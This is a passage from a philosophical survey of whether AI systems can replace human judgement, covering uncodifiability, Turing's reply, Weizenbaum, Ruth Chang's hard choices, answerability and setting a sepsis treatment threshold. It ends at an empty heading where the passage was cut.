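In moral philosophy, uncodifiability is the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what good judgement would decide is the right action in every case. John McDowell defended it in a 1979 paper on virtue, writing that however subtle and thoughtful the code, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong.

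In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the thesis that no set of rules can replace moral judgement to argue against autonomous weapons. According to the reconstruction in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they argue that an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement because it could do so only if moral judgement were codifiable, which it is not.

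Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spent most of their effort on the second premise, which has wide support. Jonathan Dancy accepts it because he denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Philosophers who favour rules concede something similar. John Stuart Mill granted that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions, and Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences, says that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. Purves and his co-authors left open what judgement requires instead of a code. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the habit of adjusting principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. They thought a programmed machine could have none of these, and made the in-principle claim in its strongest form by saying that their conclusion, if correct, holds for AI "into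 perpetuity".

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that the argument against replacing judgement with rules does not account for machine learning, in which programmers tell a machine how to draw its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Copying the workings of a brain in silicon would also get around the problem, if anyone could do it.

The reply shows that the argument relies on two different meanings of "codifiable". Judgement might be codifiable in the sense that somebody could state principles that a person could read and apply to get right answers. Or it might be codifiable in the sense that some finite program would give the right answers, even if nobody could find a readable principle in it. The first premise is true only in the program sense, because a trained network needs a program, consisting of perhaps billions of numbers and instructions for combining them, but doesn't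 need principles that anyone can state. McDowell and Mill support the second premise only in the readable sense, because they were writing about codes that people draw up.

A counting argument suggests that the second premise cannot be defended in the program sense, at least for cases that people can describe in writing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000 to the power 100, or about 10 to the power 470, descriptions of 100 words. That is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is finite. In theory, a table could pair each description that settles the right decision with that decision, and a table is a finite set of rules. Nobody could build this table, and it would not help where the decision depends on something that the description leaves out. Still, being finite does not stop a program from matching good judgement on cases where the description is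 sufficient. The more important question is whether training can produce a program of practical size that handles new cases well, and the answer may differ between systems.

Someone might plausibly object that looking up an answer in a table is not judging. This objection concerns how the machine reaches its answer, and it does not depend on the claim that judgement cannot be codified.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from July 2026, extends the argument that rules cannot replace judgement to learned systems whose workings nobody can follow. The paper argues that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, and that these capacities cannot be codified. If they could be, it adds, developers could code them into the system and probably would. That remark fits hand-written software better than it fits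 the systems the paper discusses, which have acquired much of their behaviour from data without developers coding it in.

The same paper's better argument concerns training data. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier is a legitimate target, but people who face this choice often feel that something is wrong with shooting. Designers cannot train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, but a person can hold back because of something they were not looking for.

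Not having trained on every relevant factor is a weakness in a system trained only to recognise targets. But no soldier has trained on every factor either, so the difference must lie in how people and machines handle what is new to them. A large language model's training text probably includes philosophers' discussions of the "naked soldier", and the model might well mention the issue if someone asked whether to shoot. It is less clear whether a system would notice the issue unprompted in a video feed.

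The paper advises people to apply their judgement to the opaque system itself, and does not conclude that they should make every decision themselves. An operator should learn the signs that the system is near the limit of what it can do, much as a handler does with an animal. This advice is sensible even if the argument from uncodifiability fails.

### Turing's reply

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Its premise is that nobody can write down what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. For example, one rule tells drivers to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but a fault might make both lights appear together. On this argument, people would be machines if they regulated their lives by a complete set of such rules, and the conclusion is that they are not machines because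 they have no such rules.

Turing pointed out that the argument is invalid as it stands. It has the same form as "If Rex were a cat, he would be an animal; Rex is not a cat; so Rex is not an animal." Turing suspected that people missed the mistake because they confused two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts that people can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to the human body, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Turing accepted that people would not be machines if no complete laws of behaviour governed them, but the evidence concerns rules of conduct. Only scientific observation could uncover laws of behaviour, and he could think of no circumstances in which anyone could say that they had searched enough and there were none.

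Turing also gave the example of a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Laws can completely govern a system even if an observer cannot find them.

A trained model's stored numbers, and the arithmetic that combines them, are complete laws of its behaviour. But like a driver, the model need not have a complete set of rules of conduct. So although McDowell shows that no code of conduct is complete, this does not distinguish people from trained models.

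Dreyfus thought Turing's reply was of little use to AI. Even if laws of physics govern the brain, they are not rules for processing information, so they don't tell a programmer what to write. That was a serious difficulty when programmers had to write everything, but it matters less now that developers can train a working program without first discovering the laws of behaviour.

Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, said that Turing meant "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy. Turing wanted people to take seriously that computers were "not merely calculating engines". He showed that the fact that people live without a complete rule book does not prove that machines cannot judge, though he did not show that they can.

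### One process, two descriptions

A more general reply to the claim that a machine only calculates is that people can describe the same process at several levels. A chess program multiplies and compares numbers, and it also protects its queen. Both descriptions are true, but the second is more useful for predicting what the program will do when its queen is under attack. An account of a machine's arithmetic does not by itself rule out judgement, just as an account of a doctor's neurons does not rule out a diagnosis.

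The reply removes the word "only", but it does not show that any machine judges. A pocket calculator working out sales tax doesn't judge at any level of description. Anyone who claims that a system judges at some level needs evidence at that level, such as decisions that change when a relevant fact changes but not when only the wording does, including in cases unlike those in its training data.

A critic may also say that a computer simulating judgement does not really judge, just as a computer simulating a storm makes nothing wet at any level. But a computer that simulates addition really adds. Judgement in the minimal sense seems closer to addition, since a system that reliably works out what cases call for has worked it out. If judgement includes caring about the outcome, as Smith thought, simulating it may be more like simulating a storm.

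The reply bears directly on a claim from December 2025 in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that an LLM's judgement "is simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context". A token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes the probability of every possible next token given all the earlier ones, written P(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ). The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk through a network of possible continuations. They argue that nothing in the walk pulls it towards truth, and that what looks like a conclusion is only the point where the walk ends.

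The description of the output is accurate, but it leaves open how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where any judging would have to happen. To put a high probability on "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model that has never seen that calculation must in some way work out the product. The board-game models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss likewise predicted moves by tracking the position. The formula also fits people. Anyone who dictates a letter has some probability of saying each possible next word, given the words so far and the circumstances. One could describe a judge's ruling as a walk of this kind even though the judge used judgement to reach it.

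Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that people can withhold judgement while an LLM must predict. An LLM must produce a token, but its tokens can spell out "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such phrases are only more language and reflect no internal signal of confidence. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether a model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

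Their case also includes arguments that don't depend on the next-token formula. They compare human and machine judgement at seven stages, and some of the differences they allege are at the level where judging would take place. They cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships, and they argue that models have no goals or values of their own and lose nothing by being wrong. The levels reply doesn't answer any of these arguments. However, the experimental findings can go out of date, and their claim that LLMs lack "any genuine reasoning" is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that such models now do.

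### Purposes that come from people

The philosopher Daniel Stader also draws on Kant and Arendt. In 2024 he agreed that judgement and calculation differ in kind, but argued that this is why calculation never replaces judgement, contrary to what Arendt and Weizenbaum feared. An algorithm has no purpose or meaning until people give it one. Even a perfect description of the program that runs a traffic light, for example, would not explain what a traffic light is.

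Stader illustrates the point with a recipe. A cook adds a dash of salt without measuring it, but someone designing a machine to bake the same cake has to decide how much salt to add, when, and where in the bowl. The machine then follows those decisions and cannot change them. Neural networks work differently, but they too depend on people's earlier choices about which data to collect and how to represent them.

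Stader infers that people can use the output of an algorithm only in a "prejudiced" way. He uses the word neutrally. Like Arendt and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he thinks that everyone relies on earlier judgements, because nobody could get through a day while judging everything afresh. He asks developers to disclose the assumptions and the choice of data behind a system, which he considers more important than explaining its internal workings.

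Stader is right that the purposes come from people, but some judgement can still be replaced. Suppose a bank used to have an officer assess each loan application and now decides by credit score alone. The bank still relies on the designers' judgement about what makes a good risk, but the officer no longer judges each applicant. Most people who worry about replacement have that loss in mind. Taking a purpose from someone else doesn't prevent judging either, since a football referee takes the game's purpose and rules from others and still has to judge. Stader could answer that the referee belongs to a tradition and faces an open future, while an algorithm merely runs again on different data. But then the argument depends on a view of what it takes to be a judge rather than on where the purpose came from.

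His observation is most useful for step 3, the claim that some decisions at every stage need judgement. Someone has to decide what a system is for, what to measure and what to count as success, even if the finished system can judge. This doesn't show that a person must decide again each time the system runs.

### How much the arguments from rules support

These arguments fail to show that computers cannot, even in principle, replace human judgement. They would need the premise that a computer can do only what somebody could state as a rule, which machine learning has made false, or the premise that no program could match human judgement. Neither the regress of rules nor the uncodifiability of judgement is evidence for that second premise.

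These arguments are stronger against particular systems as they are now built. If the features that the Epic Sepsis Model uses don't capture what matters about a patient, the score cannot reflect it, however well the model was trained. Kant's doctor, who knows many rules but cannot judge how they apply to a particular case, illustrates this limitation well, and hand-written programs share it. Language models have it to a lesser degree because they accept any description that someone can type, but someone must still mention the relevant fact or the model must ask for it.

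McDowell's remark supports the weakest claim, that AI systems judge unreliably, if it is read as a forecast about trained systems. The forecast is that however much data developers use, a system will sometimes give answers that strike competent people as wrong. This is very likely true of every system now in use, but it is also true of doctors and referees, so the forecast alone gives no reason to prefer a person.

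## Arguments that judging takes commitment and answerability

Suppose a judge sentences a defendant by tossing a coin, and the sentence happens to be the one a careful judge would have chosen. The defendant could still fairly complain that nobody had judged the case. Several writers think that an AI system might likewise give the right answer every time and still not have judged. They disagree about what else judging takes. Smith thought the judge must have something at stake, while others require a commitment or someone who will answer for the decision. These arguments don't depend on machines making mistakes, so better performance cannot refute them. But the writers mean more by "judging" than deciding what a case calls for when no rule settles it.

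### Tasks that Weizenbaum would keep from computers

Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was alarmed when its users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage, in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes get them right. He objects that they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

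The passage contains two arguments. The first is that nobody should now give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise. This argument would no longer apply if someone found out how. The second is meant to be permanent, and Weizenbaum explained it in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), after McCarthy, an AI pioneer, attacked the book. Weizenbaum says that he sees no limit to the intelligence a computer could attain, but that its intelligence must always remain alien to some human affairs because it learns from a different experience of the world. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) adds that he accepted that a computer might develop a sense of itself, but still held that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought.

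Weizenbaum's permanent argument has weakened since 1976. A language model learns from what people have written about grief, guilt and punishment. This is not the same as living through them, but it is much closer to human experience than anything the computers of his time received. Weizenbaum also never says exactly which bases for a decision are unacceptable. If a program and a good judge both reduce a sentence because the defendant acted under threat, it isn't obvious that only the judge's basis is acceptable.

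Weizenbaum argued more specifically in a dispute with McCarthy over psychotherapy. By his account, McCarthy could see no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. A surgeon has to keep some distance from a patient to cut, he wrote, but should still see a whole person underneath. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) describes a related worry, that a program following its instructions would only pretend to sympathise.

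The comparison with lobotomy is a good answer to McCarthy, because a treatment can succeed by one measure and do great harm by another. But whether patients who confide in a program come to see themselves as objects is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for someone who cannot get a human therapist. The argument is about how a task affects the people involved, so it doesn't depend on the claim that machines cannot judge. It applies to therapy and perhaps to sentencing, where being treated as a person is part of what people need, but it has little bearing on setting the threshold for a sepsis alert.

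### A week of pain or a year of headaches

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a more exact account of what a machine would leave out. She uses "hard choice" to mean a choice between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, mentions a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Suppose two treatments have these side effects and are otherwise alike, so that only the pain matters. After thinking it over, the patient judges that neither treatment is better.

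Chang uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to test whether the week of pain and the year of headaches are equally good. Suppose the doctor can shorten the week of pain to six days, which is clearly better than the full week. If the two original options were equally good, the six days would also have to be better than the year of headaches, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But the patient may reasonably think that even six days of severe pain is no better than the year of headaches, in which case the original options were not equally good.

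The same argument can be put in numbers. Let *v* be the value of an option. If A and B are equal, then *v*(A) = *v*(B). The improvement makes *v*(A+) greater than *v*(A), and therefore greater than *v*(B), but the patient denies that A+ is better than B. So we cannot give each option a single number that fits all the patient's judgements.

Chang rejects three other explanations of why such choices are hard. She thinks a lack of information does not explain the difficulty, because the small-improvement argument also works for matters over which people have authority, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them right now. Nor, she argues, does the lack of a common unit of value, because people can rank things without one. Nobody doubts, for example, that a lifetime achievement contributes more to a life than a slice of apple pie. Finally, if the options could not be compared at all,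 reason could give no guidance, but Chang replies that people often deliberate about a hard choice and rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options.

She therefore proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options are "on a par" when they differ in value by some amount, but the difference favours neither. Roughly, they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value, like an original but badly developed essay and a solid, unoriginal one that both deserve a B.

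| How A relates to B | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference zero? | Response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | No | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | Yes | Pick either |
| On a par | No | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | No difference to assess | No difference to assess | Plump for one, without guidance from reason |

Some philosophers deny that parity exists. John Broome explains these cases by vagueness. He argues that "better" has no sharp boundary, so there may be no fact about whether the week is better than the year. A smaller group holds that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that people cannot tell which. Both views can explain why a small improvement doesn't settle the matter. It may be too small to move the options out of the range where "better" is vague, or to overcome the patient's ignorance. Ignorance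 is a plausible explanation for the two treatments, since few people can predict what a year of headaches would be like. The desserts support Chang's view better, because the diner has just tasted both.

Chang objects that the vagueness view would always make an arbitrary decision rational, and so would miss how serious hard choices are. This won't persuade anyone who already thinks tossing a coin would be fine in such cases. The small-improvement argument is good evidence that people don't treat the options as equal, but showing that the options stand in a fourth relation takes further argument.

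### Committing, drifting and tossing a coin

Chang's leading example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy. Law offers financial security, philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and for some people the two are on a par. In that case, the reasons the world supplies, which Chang calls "given" reasons, do not settle the choice. But a person can commit to one feature of one career, such as the excitement, by putting herself behind it, and Chang thinks this creates a new, "will-based" reason. The person may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while somebody else in the same position who commits to security may have most reason to become a lawyer.

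Given reasons still limit which reasons people can create by willing them, so nobody can create a good reason for murder this way. Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else to accept it, and the person who made it can later give it up.

Tossing a coin would select a career without creating a will-based reason for it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, a coin toss is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never in a hard choice. This is hard to reconcile with her view that it's rational to drift, for example into law because it will please one's parents, without standing behind anything, since a drifter creates no will-based reason either. Chang can say that the drifter at least chooses the option intentionally, but that seems a small difference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*,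 agrees with her about momentous choices but considers a coin toss entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass those to a person, rather than have people make every decision. She thinks it is too late to insist that machines only assist, since algorithms already choose what news people read and who gets a mortgage. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview, she complains that current systems force a ranking on the options. She compares the result to obeying well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine is not a bad choice, but the child becomes the person the parents had in mind. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to redesign AI along these lines, which is supported by a British grant for AI safety research.

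According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argues that although a machine might learn to predict what someone would commit to, human and machine values will still diverge unless the person actually makes the commitment. In her theory, the new reason exists only once the person commits, so an accurate prediction does not create it, just as accurately predicting that two people will marry does not make them married.

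If Chang is right, some decisions must be left to the person whose life they will shape, however capable machines become. Neither a machine nor a wise friend could commit on the patient's behalf, and a doctor who chose the week of pain without asking would take away the patient's chance to commit, just as a program would. Putting some other human in the loop, such as a loan officer or a hospital administrator, does not meet this requirement.

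Institutions also make many decisions in which a personal commitment would be out of place. Suppose a housing official has one flat and two families whose claims are on a par. The official shouldn't use the choice to become a certain kind of person. The families need an answer that the office can defend and would give again next week, and a published tie-breaking rule, or even a lottery, might serve them better. An institution can arguably commit itself too, perhaps to putting families with young children first, but it would do so when it set its policy, and staff or software could then apply the policy to each case.

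Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* draws on Chang to argue that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice, not on its stakes or whether it is personal. On its own, this test would let a machine decide a matter of life and death that had a clear answer, but would require a human to make a difficult choice about what to eat. Stakes surely matter too, if only because mistaking a hard case for an easy one does more harm when a life depends on it.

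### Why optimisers find no choice hard

AI agents, as developers usually build them, have difficulty recognising hard choices. Wang explains that most are optimisers, which output whichever option does best on their objectives. A self-driving car, for example, may add up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort and slow progress for each possible path, then take the path with the lowest total. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical view. Because each total is a single number, one path must score better than another or the two must tie. The example of the two treatments shows why single numbers cannot represent a hard choice.

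Another method, Pareto optimisation, does not use a single score. It discards any option that another option matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used US transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers. Sending a liver further can give sicker patients a better chance of getting one, but increases transport time and cost. The researchers ruled out the policies that failed this test and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

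A list of surviving options does not show which choices between them are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both survive, because each is better in some respect. Equally good options can survive too. A further step would be needed to separate hard choices from easy ones and ties, and Wang finds no such step in the usual methods.

Wang sketches a possible solution that draws on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury. The agent would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights, all of them permissible, and would treat a choice as hard when the models ranked the options differently. Suppose that Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A model that gives cost a weight of 0.6 and architecture 0.4 puts Lisbon ahead by 6.8 to 6.2, while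 a model with the weights reversed puts Barcelona ahead by the same margin. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its cost score rises to 8.5, the second model still puts Barcelona ahead, by 6.8 to 6.4, so the small improvement does not settle the choice. In a single model with equal weights, the cities would have tied at 6.5, and the same improvement would have put Lisbon ahead.

Wang has not tested this design and expects it to be slower and more expensive. An agent built this way would nonetheless detect hard choices by calculating, so the trouble lies in a common way of building agents, not in calculation itself. People would still have to judge which weights are permissible, but they could do so while designing the agent. Someone who attributes hard choices to vagueness could use the same design and treat the models as different ways of making "better" precise.

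Language models do not fit this analysis neatly. Wang argues that a model that recommends Lisbon isn't choosing, because it predicts text in the role of someone who chooses and has no holiday of its own to plan. But this again doesn't explain how the model arrives at its answer, and the argument is less convincing for software agents that book the flights. Wang adds that no study has shown that language models can tell hard choices from ties or uncertainty, and doubts that behaviour alone could show it. Researchers could probably test part of this by asking a model to compare A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B. A model that consistently ranked A+ above A but refused to rank A+ above B would not be treating A and B as equal, although it might still be uncertain.

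Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it must still resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option by deliberating and changing its own priorities. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent do this as people do. Some systems can modify their own objectives, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion here and leaves open what later systems might do. Wang also doubts that giving agents this freedom would be wise, because they might adopt priorities that their users would reject.

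Chang would pass hard choices to a human, which Wang thinks is often impractical. A car might face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious dangers. The same is probably true of automated trading and of some medical and military systems. Handing over works better when choices are infrequent and not urgent. Where no person can step in, the agent could pick at random, which is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer. Wang worries that a random pick breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so makes the agent less accountable. This matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which most philosophers seem to doubt.

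### Who stands behind a machine's statement

Answerability can matter even when the options are not on a par and the output is a plain statement, such as "this patient is at high risk of sepsis". Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's statement can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

One argument combines the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything with the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action. A speaker who says that a wire is copper commits to defending that claim and to accepting what follows from it, such as that the wire conducts electricity. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave, has not grasped what the words commit a speaker to. If asserting requires responsibility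 and machines cannot bear it, then machines cannot assert anything.

Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as one could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not claimed anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks. A person who vouches for the machine turns its output into a claim that somebody can answer for. Usually a designer, manufacturer or regulator has already vouched for it, so users believe they are relying on the machine when they are relying on other people.

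If the parrot has been right 99 times out of 100, its squawk is good evidence of something red, whether or not anyone has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady therefore go too far when they write that without a human voucher a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless". They could rightly reply that whoever relies on the bird's record is responsible for doing so, but the record is still what makes the squawk worth believing. A voucher is valuable for a different reason, since it gives people someone to question and hold to account if the squawk is wrong.

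Their explanation of why machines cannot be responsible is also open to dispute, as they acknowledge. They think talk of remorse and punishment makes sense only for beings with expressive faces and bodies, and ask what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. But people regularly hold companies answerable, even though companies have no faces. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports that the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like organisations, with a form of moral and legal responsibility of their own.

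Even if List is wrong about AI systems, an organisation can answer for a machine. Danaher summarises a European Commission report on self-driving cars that distinguishes between publicly accounting for a harm, paying compensation for it and being morally to blame for it. A hospital can explain why it acts on sepsis alerts and can compensate a patient harmed by a false alert, even if no single employee decided how the system should treat that patient. Blame is harder to assign to an organisation, and people who want a culprit may not be satisfied with a hospital's explanation.

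Sparrow and Flenady do not require anyone to approve each output. The person who vouches for a machine also need not always be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. The 2026 study of the sepsis model's second version, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, is the sort of evidence that person could use, and one decision to rely on the model could cover many thousands of alerts. The community can later withdraw its trust, so the gap is never permanently closed. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they had no way to check. A nurse who must accept or reject an alert in seconds may be in that position, even though the nurse's name is on the record.

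### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

Danaher argues that it can sometimes be a welcome relief if nobody is responsible for what a machine does, though most writers on the subject assume this is bad. For example, a doctor might have two patients, aged 80 and 50, and enough time and equipment to save only one. Danaher calls such a choice tragic if neither obligation outweighs the other, so that the doctor wrongs somebody whatever she does.

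Danaher describes how people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, leave it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Each way has drawbacks, and leaving the choice to a colleague passes much of the burden to the colleague. Danaher thinks leaving it to a machine can have less serious drawbacks, provided people accept that nobody will then be fully responsible for the outcome. He claims only that this is sometimes the best course.

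Some moral philosophers deny that tragic choices exist. A consequentialist might count the years of healthy life each patient could expect and conclude that the doctor should save the patient with more. A doctor who did so would have done nothing wrong, and a machine could do the counting. Danaher, following the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, thinks this does not fit how people experience such choices. Doctors may well feel guilty after making one, but a person can feel guilty without having done wrong, so the feeling is weak evidence that the choice was tragic.

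Delegation may also move the burden to somebody else. Before a hospital can use a program to allocate ventilators, someone has to decide how much a patient's age should count against the chance of survival, and that person decides for every future patient at once. Danaher recognises that some designs make the burden heavier, and speaks of a "meta-tragedy" in designing such machines. The dead patient's family may also want to know why the other patient got the ventilator. The hospital could explain this to them honestly without making the doctor carry the guilt, so someone can be answerable while the doctor still gets part of the relief Danaher wants.

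Danaher would sometimes let a machine make the kind of choice that Chang wants machines to return to people. Their advice conflicts less than it seems because their examples differ in who bears the result. A patient who chooses between a week of pain and a year of headaches will live with the outcome and may gain something by committing to the choice. When a doctor chooses which of two patients to save, her commitment to one does not help the other.

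## Whether missing judgement implies a human at every stage

Even if no AI system can judge, a person must decide something at every stage of a system's life only if steps 3 and 4 also hold. Step 3 is that every stage involves some decisions that need judgement. Step 4 is that a person has to supply that judgement at that stage, because nobody can supply it earlier. Step 3 is fairly easy to support. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, and people on both sides often share a low opinion of what machines can do.

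### What a missed case costs

A hospital might have a model that estimates each patient's probability of having sepsis. (The Epic model's score is not a probability, so a hospital using it would first have to find out how often patients with a given score have sepsis.) The doctors can start treatment or wait, and either may be a mistake. The cost of treating a patient who does not have sepsis (a false positive) is C_FP, which includes side effects and the risk of antibiotic resistance. The cost of failing to treat a patient who does have sepsis (a false negative) is C_FN, which may include the patient's death.

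Let *p* be the probability that the patient has sepsis. Treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Waiting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Treatment has the lower expected cost when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which is the same as

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a case and treating needlessly are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose a patient has a 0.2 probability of having the condition. If each mistake counts as 1 unit of harm, treating has an expected harm of 0.8 and waiting has 0.2, so the hospital should wait. If a miss counts as 9 units, the expected harm of waiting rises to 1.8, so the hospital should treat. The model's estimate is the same in both cases, and it may be as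 good as anyone could make it.

A program could also calculate the ratio of the harms, but the calculation would rest on human judgements. Health economists can estimate how many years of healthy life each mistake takes away. Using those estimates to set the ratio means somebody has already decided that healthy years are what matters, and that a year lost by today's patient counts the same as a year lost by a stranger who later catches a resistant infection. A program could instead infer the ratio from doctors' past decisions. If they usually treat at 0.1 and above, they have acted as though a miss were nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This does not show that the doctors were right, since they may have feared lawsuits. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, object similarly to surveys that ask whom a self-driving car should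 spare in an unavoidable crash. They argue that programming the car with the average answer treats what people prefer as what ought to happen, and reduces judgement to a popular vote.

A hospital also can't avoid the choice by trying to reduce both kinds of error. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a program that catches more cancers in photographs of skin will typically also flag more harmless spots. A better program can catch more cancers with the same number of false alarms, but somebody still has to decide how many more false alarms to accept to detect one more cancer.

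Tasks that look mechanical also involve choices of this kind. Crootof and colleagues mention an experiment in which programmers found that turning a speed limit into code required many decisions. A programmer must decide, for example, whether a driver who drifts above the limit three times in a minute commits one offence or three. A program that ranks job applicants needs a measurable proxy for a good employee, and sales figures and length of service will favour different people. Developers who train a model to answer yes or no, and penalise both kinds of error equally, have chosen to treat them as equally serious, perhaps without noticing. Once the model is in use, somebody has to decide how large a fall in its accuracy is tolerable.

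So step 3 looks safe for most stages, but it is doubtful for use in single cases. If the hospital has settled on a threshold of 0.1, comparing a patient's 0.2 with it takes no judgement, unless something about the patient makes the threshold wrong.

### Rules, standards and the case nobody foresaw

A hospital that fixes a threshold exercises judgement in advance. Lawmakers often do the same when they choose what lawyers call a rule over a standard. "Do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. With the rule, the legislature does most of the deciding before anyone drives, while the standard leaves a police officer or court to decide afterwards, knowing the road, weather and traffic conditions. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that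 arise often and resemble one another. Sepsis alerts arise often, but it is less clear whether the patients resemble one another closely enough for a fixed threshold.

Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why laws sometimes give the wrong result. Every law is general, he wrote, but on some matters no general statement is always correct. Lawmakers therefore settle for what is true in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. He did not fault them for this, because the difficulty lies in the subject itself. When the law gets a case wrong, somebody has to correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compared this correction to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

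The threshold can go wrong in this way. Suppose the patient at 0.2 once reacted badly to the antibiotic, so treating by mistake would be three times as bad as usual. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25, and the doctor should wait. A hospital can write allergies into its rule because everybody knows about them. Aristotle was more concerned with cases nobody has thought of. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who steers around a kangaroo at night although she has never seen one.

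This is a good argument that someone must be able to depart from a rule when it gives the wrong result, but a weaker argument that someone must decide every case. Courts correct the law only in the cases that reach them. A hospital could likewise apply the threshold automatically and allow any nurse, patient or relative to object. This works only if someone notices the unusual case in time, and if machines cannot judge, nobody should rely on them to do so. A program can flag patients who are unlike those in its data, but this will catch only some unusual cases. Aristotle's point therefore supports having a person at the bedside, where harm is quick and hard to undo and a patient may be too sick to object. It is a much weaker reason to have a person approve a spam filter's decisions, because users can check the junk folder themselves.

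Moser and colleagues have a more radical objection to deciding in advance, which they take from the philosopher John Dewey. He thought that people form their standard of value while judging a situation, and that it "is not something taken from outside and applied within it". On this view, a hospital learns how bad a missed case is by dealing with missed cases, and a committee that writes down "nine times as bad" and has a program apply it has stopped judging. Dewey goes too far if Kant was right that applying a given rule also takes judgement. The objection is still useful, because people who never treat patients will probably choose a poor ratio, and a committee that has chosen one should look at what happened to the patients and choose again.

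### Control at a distance

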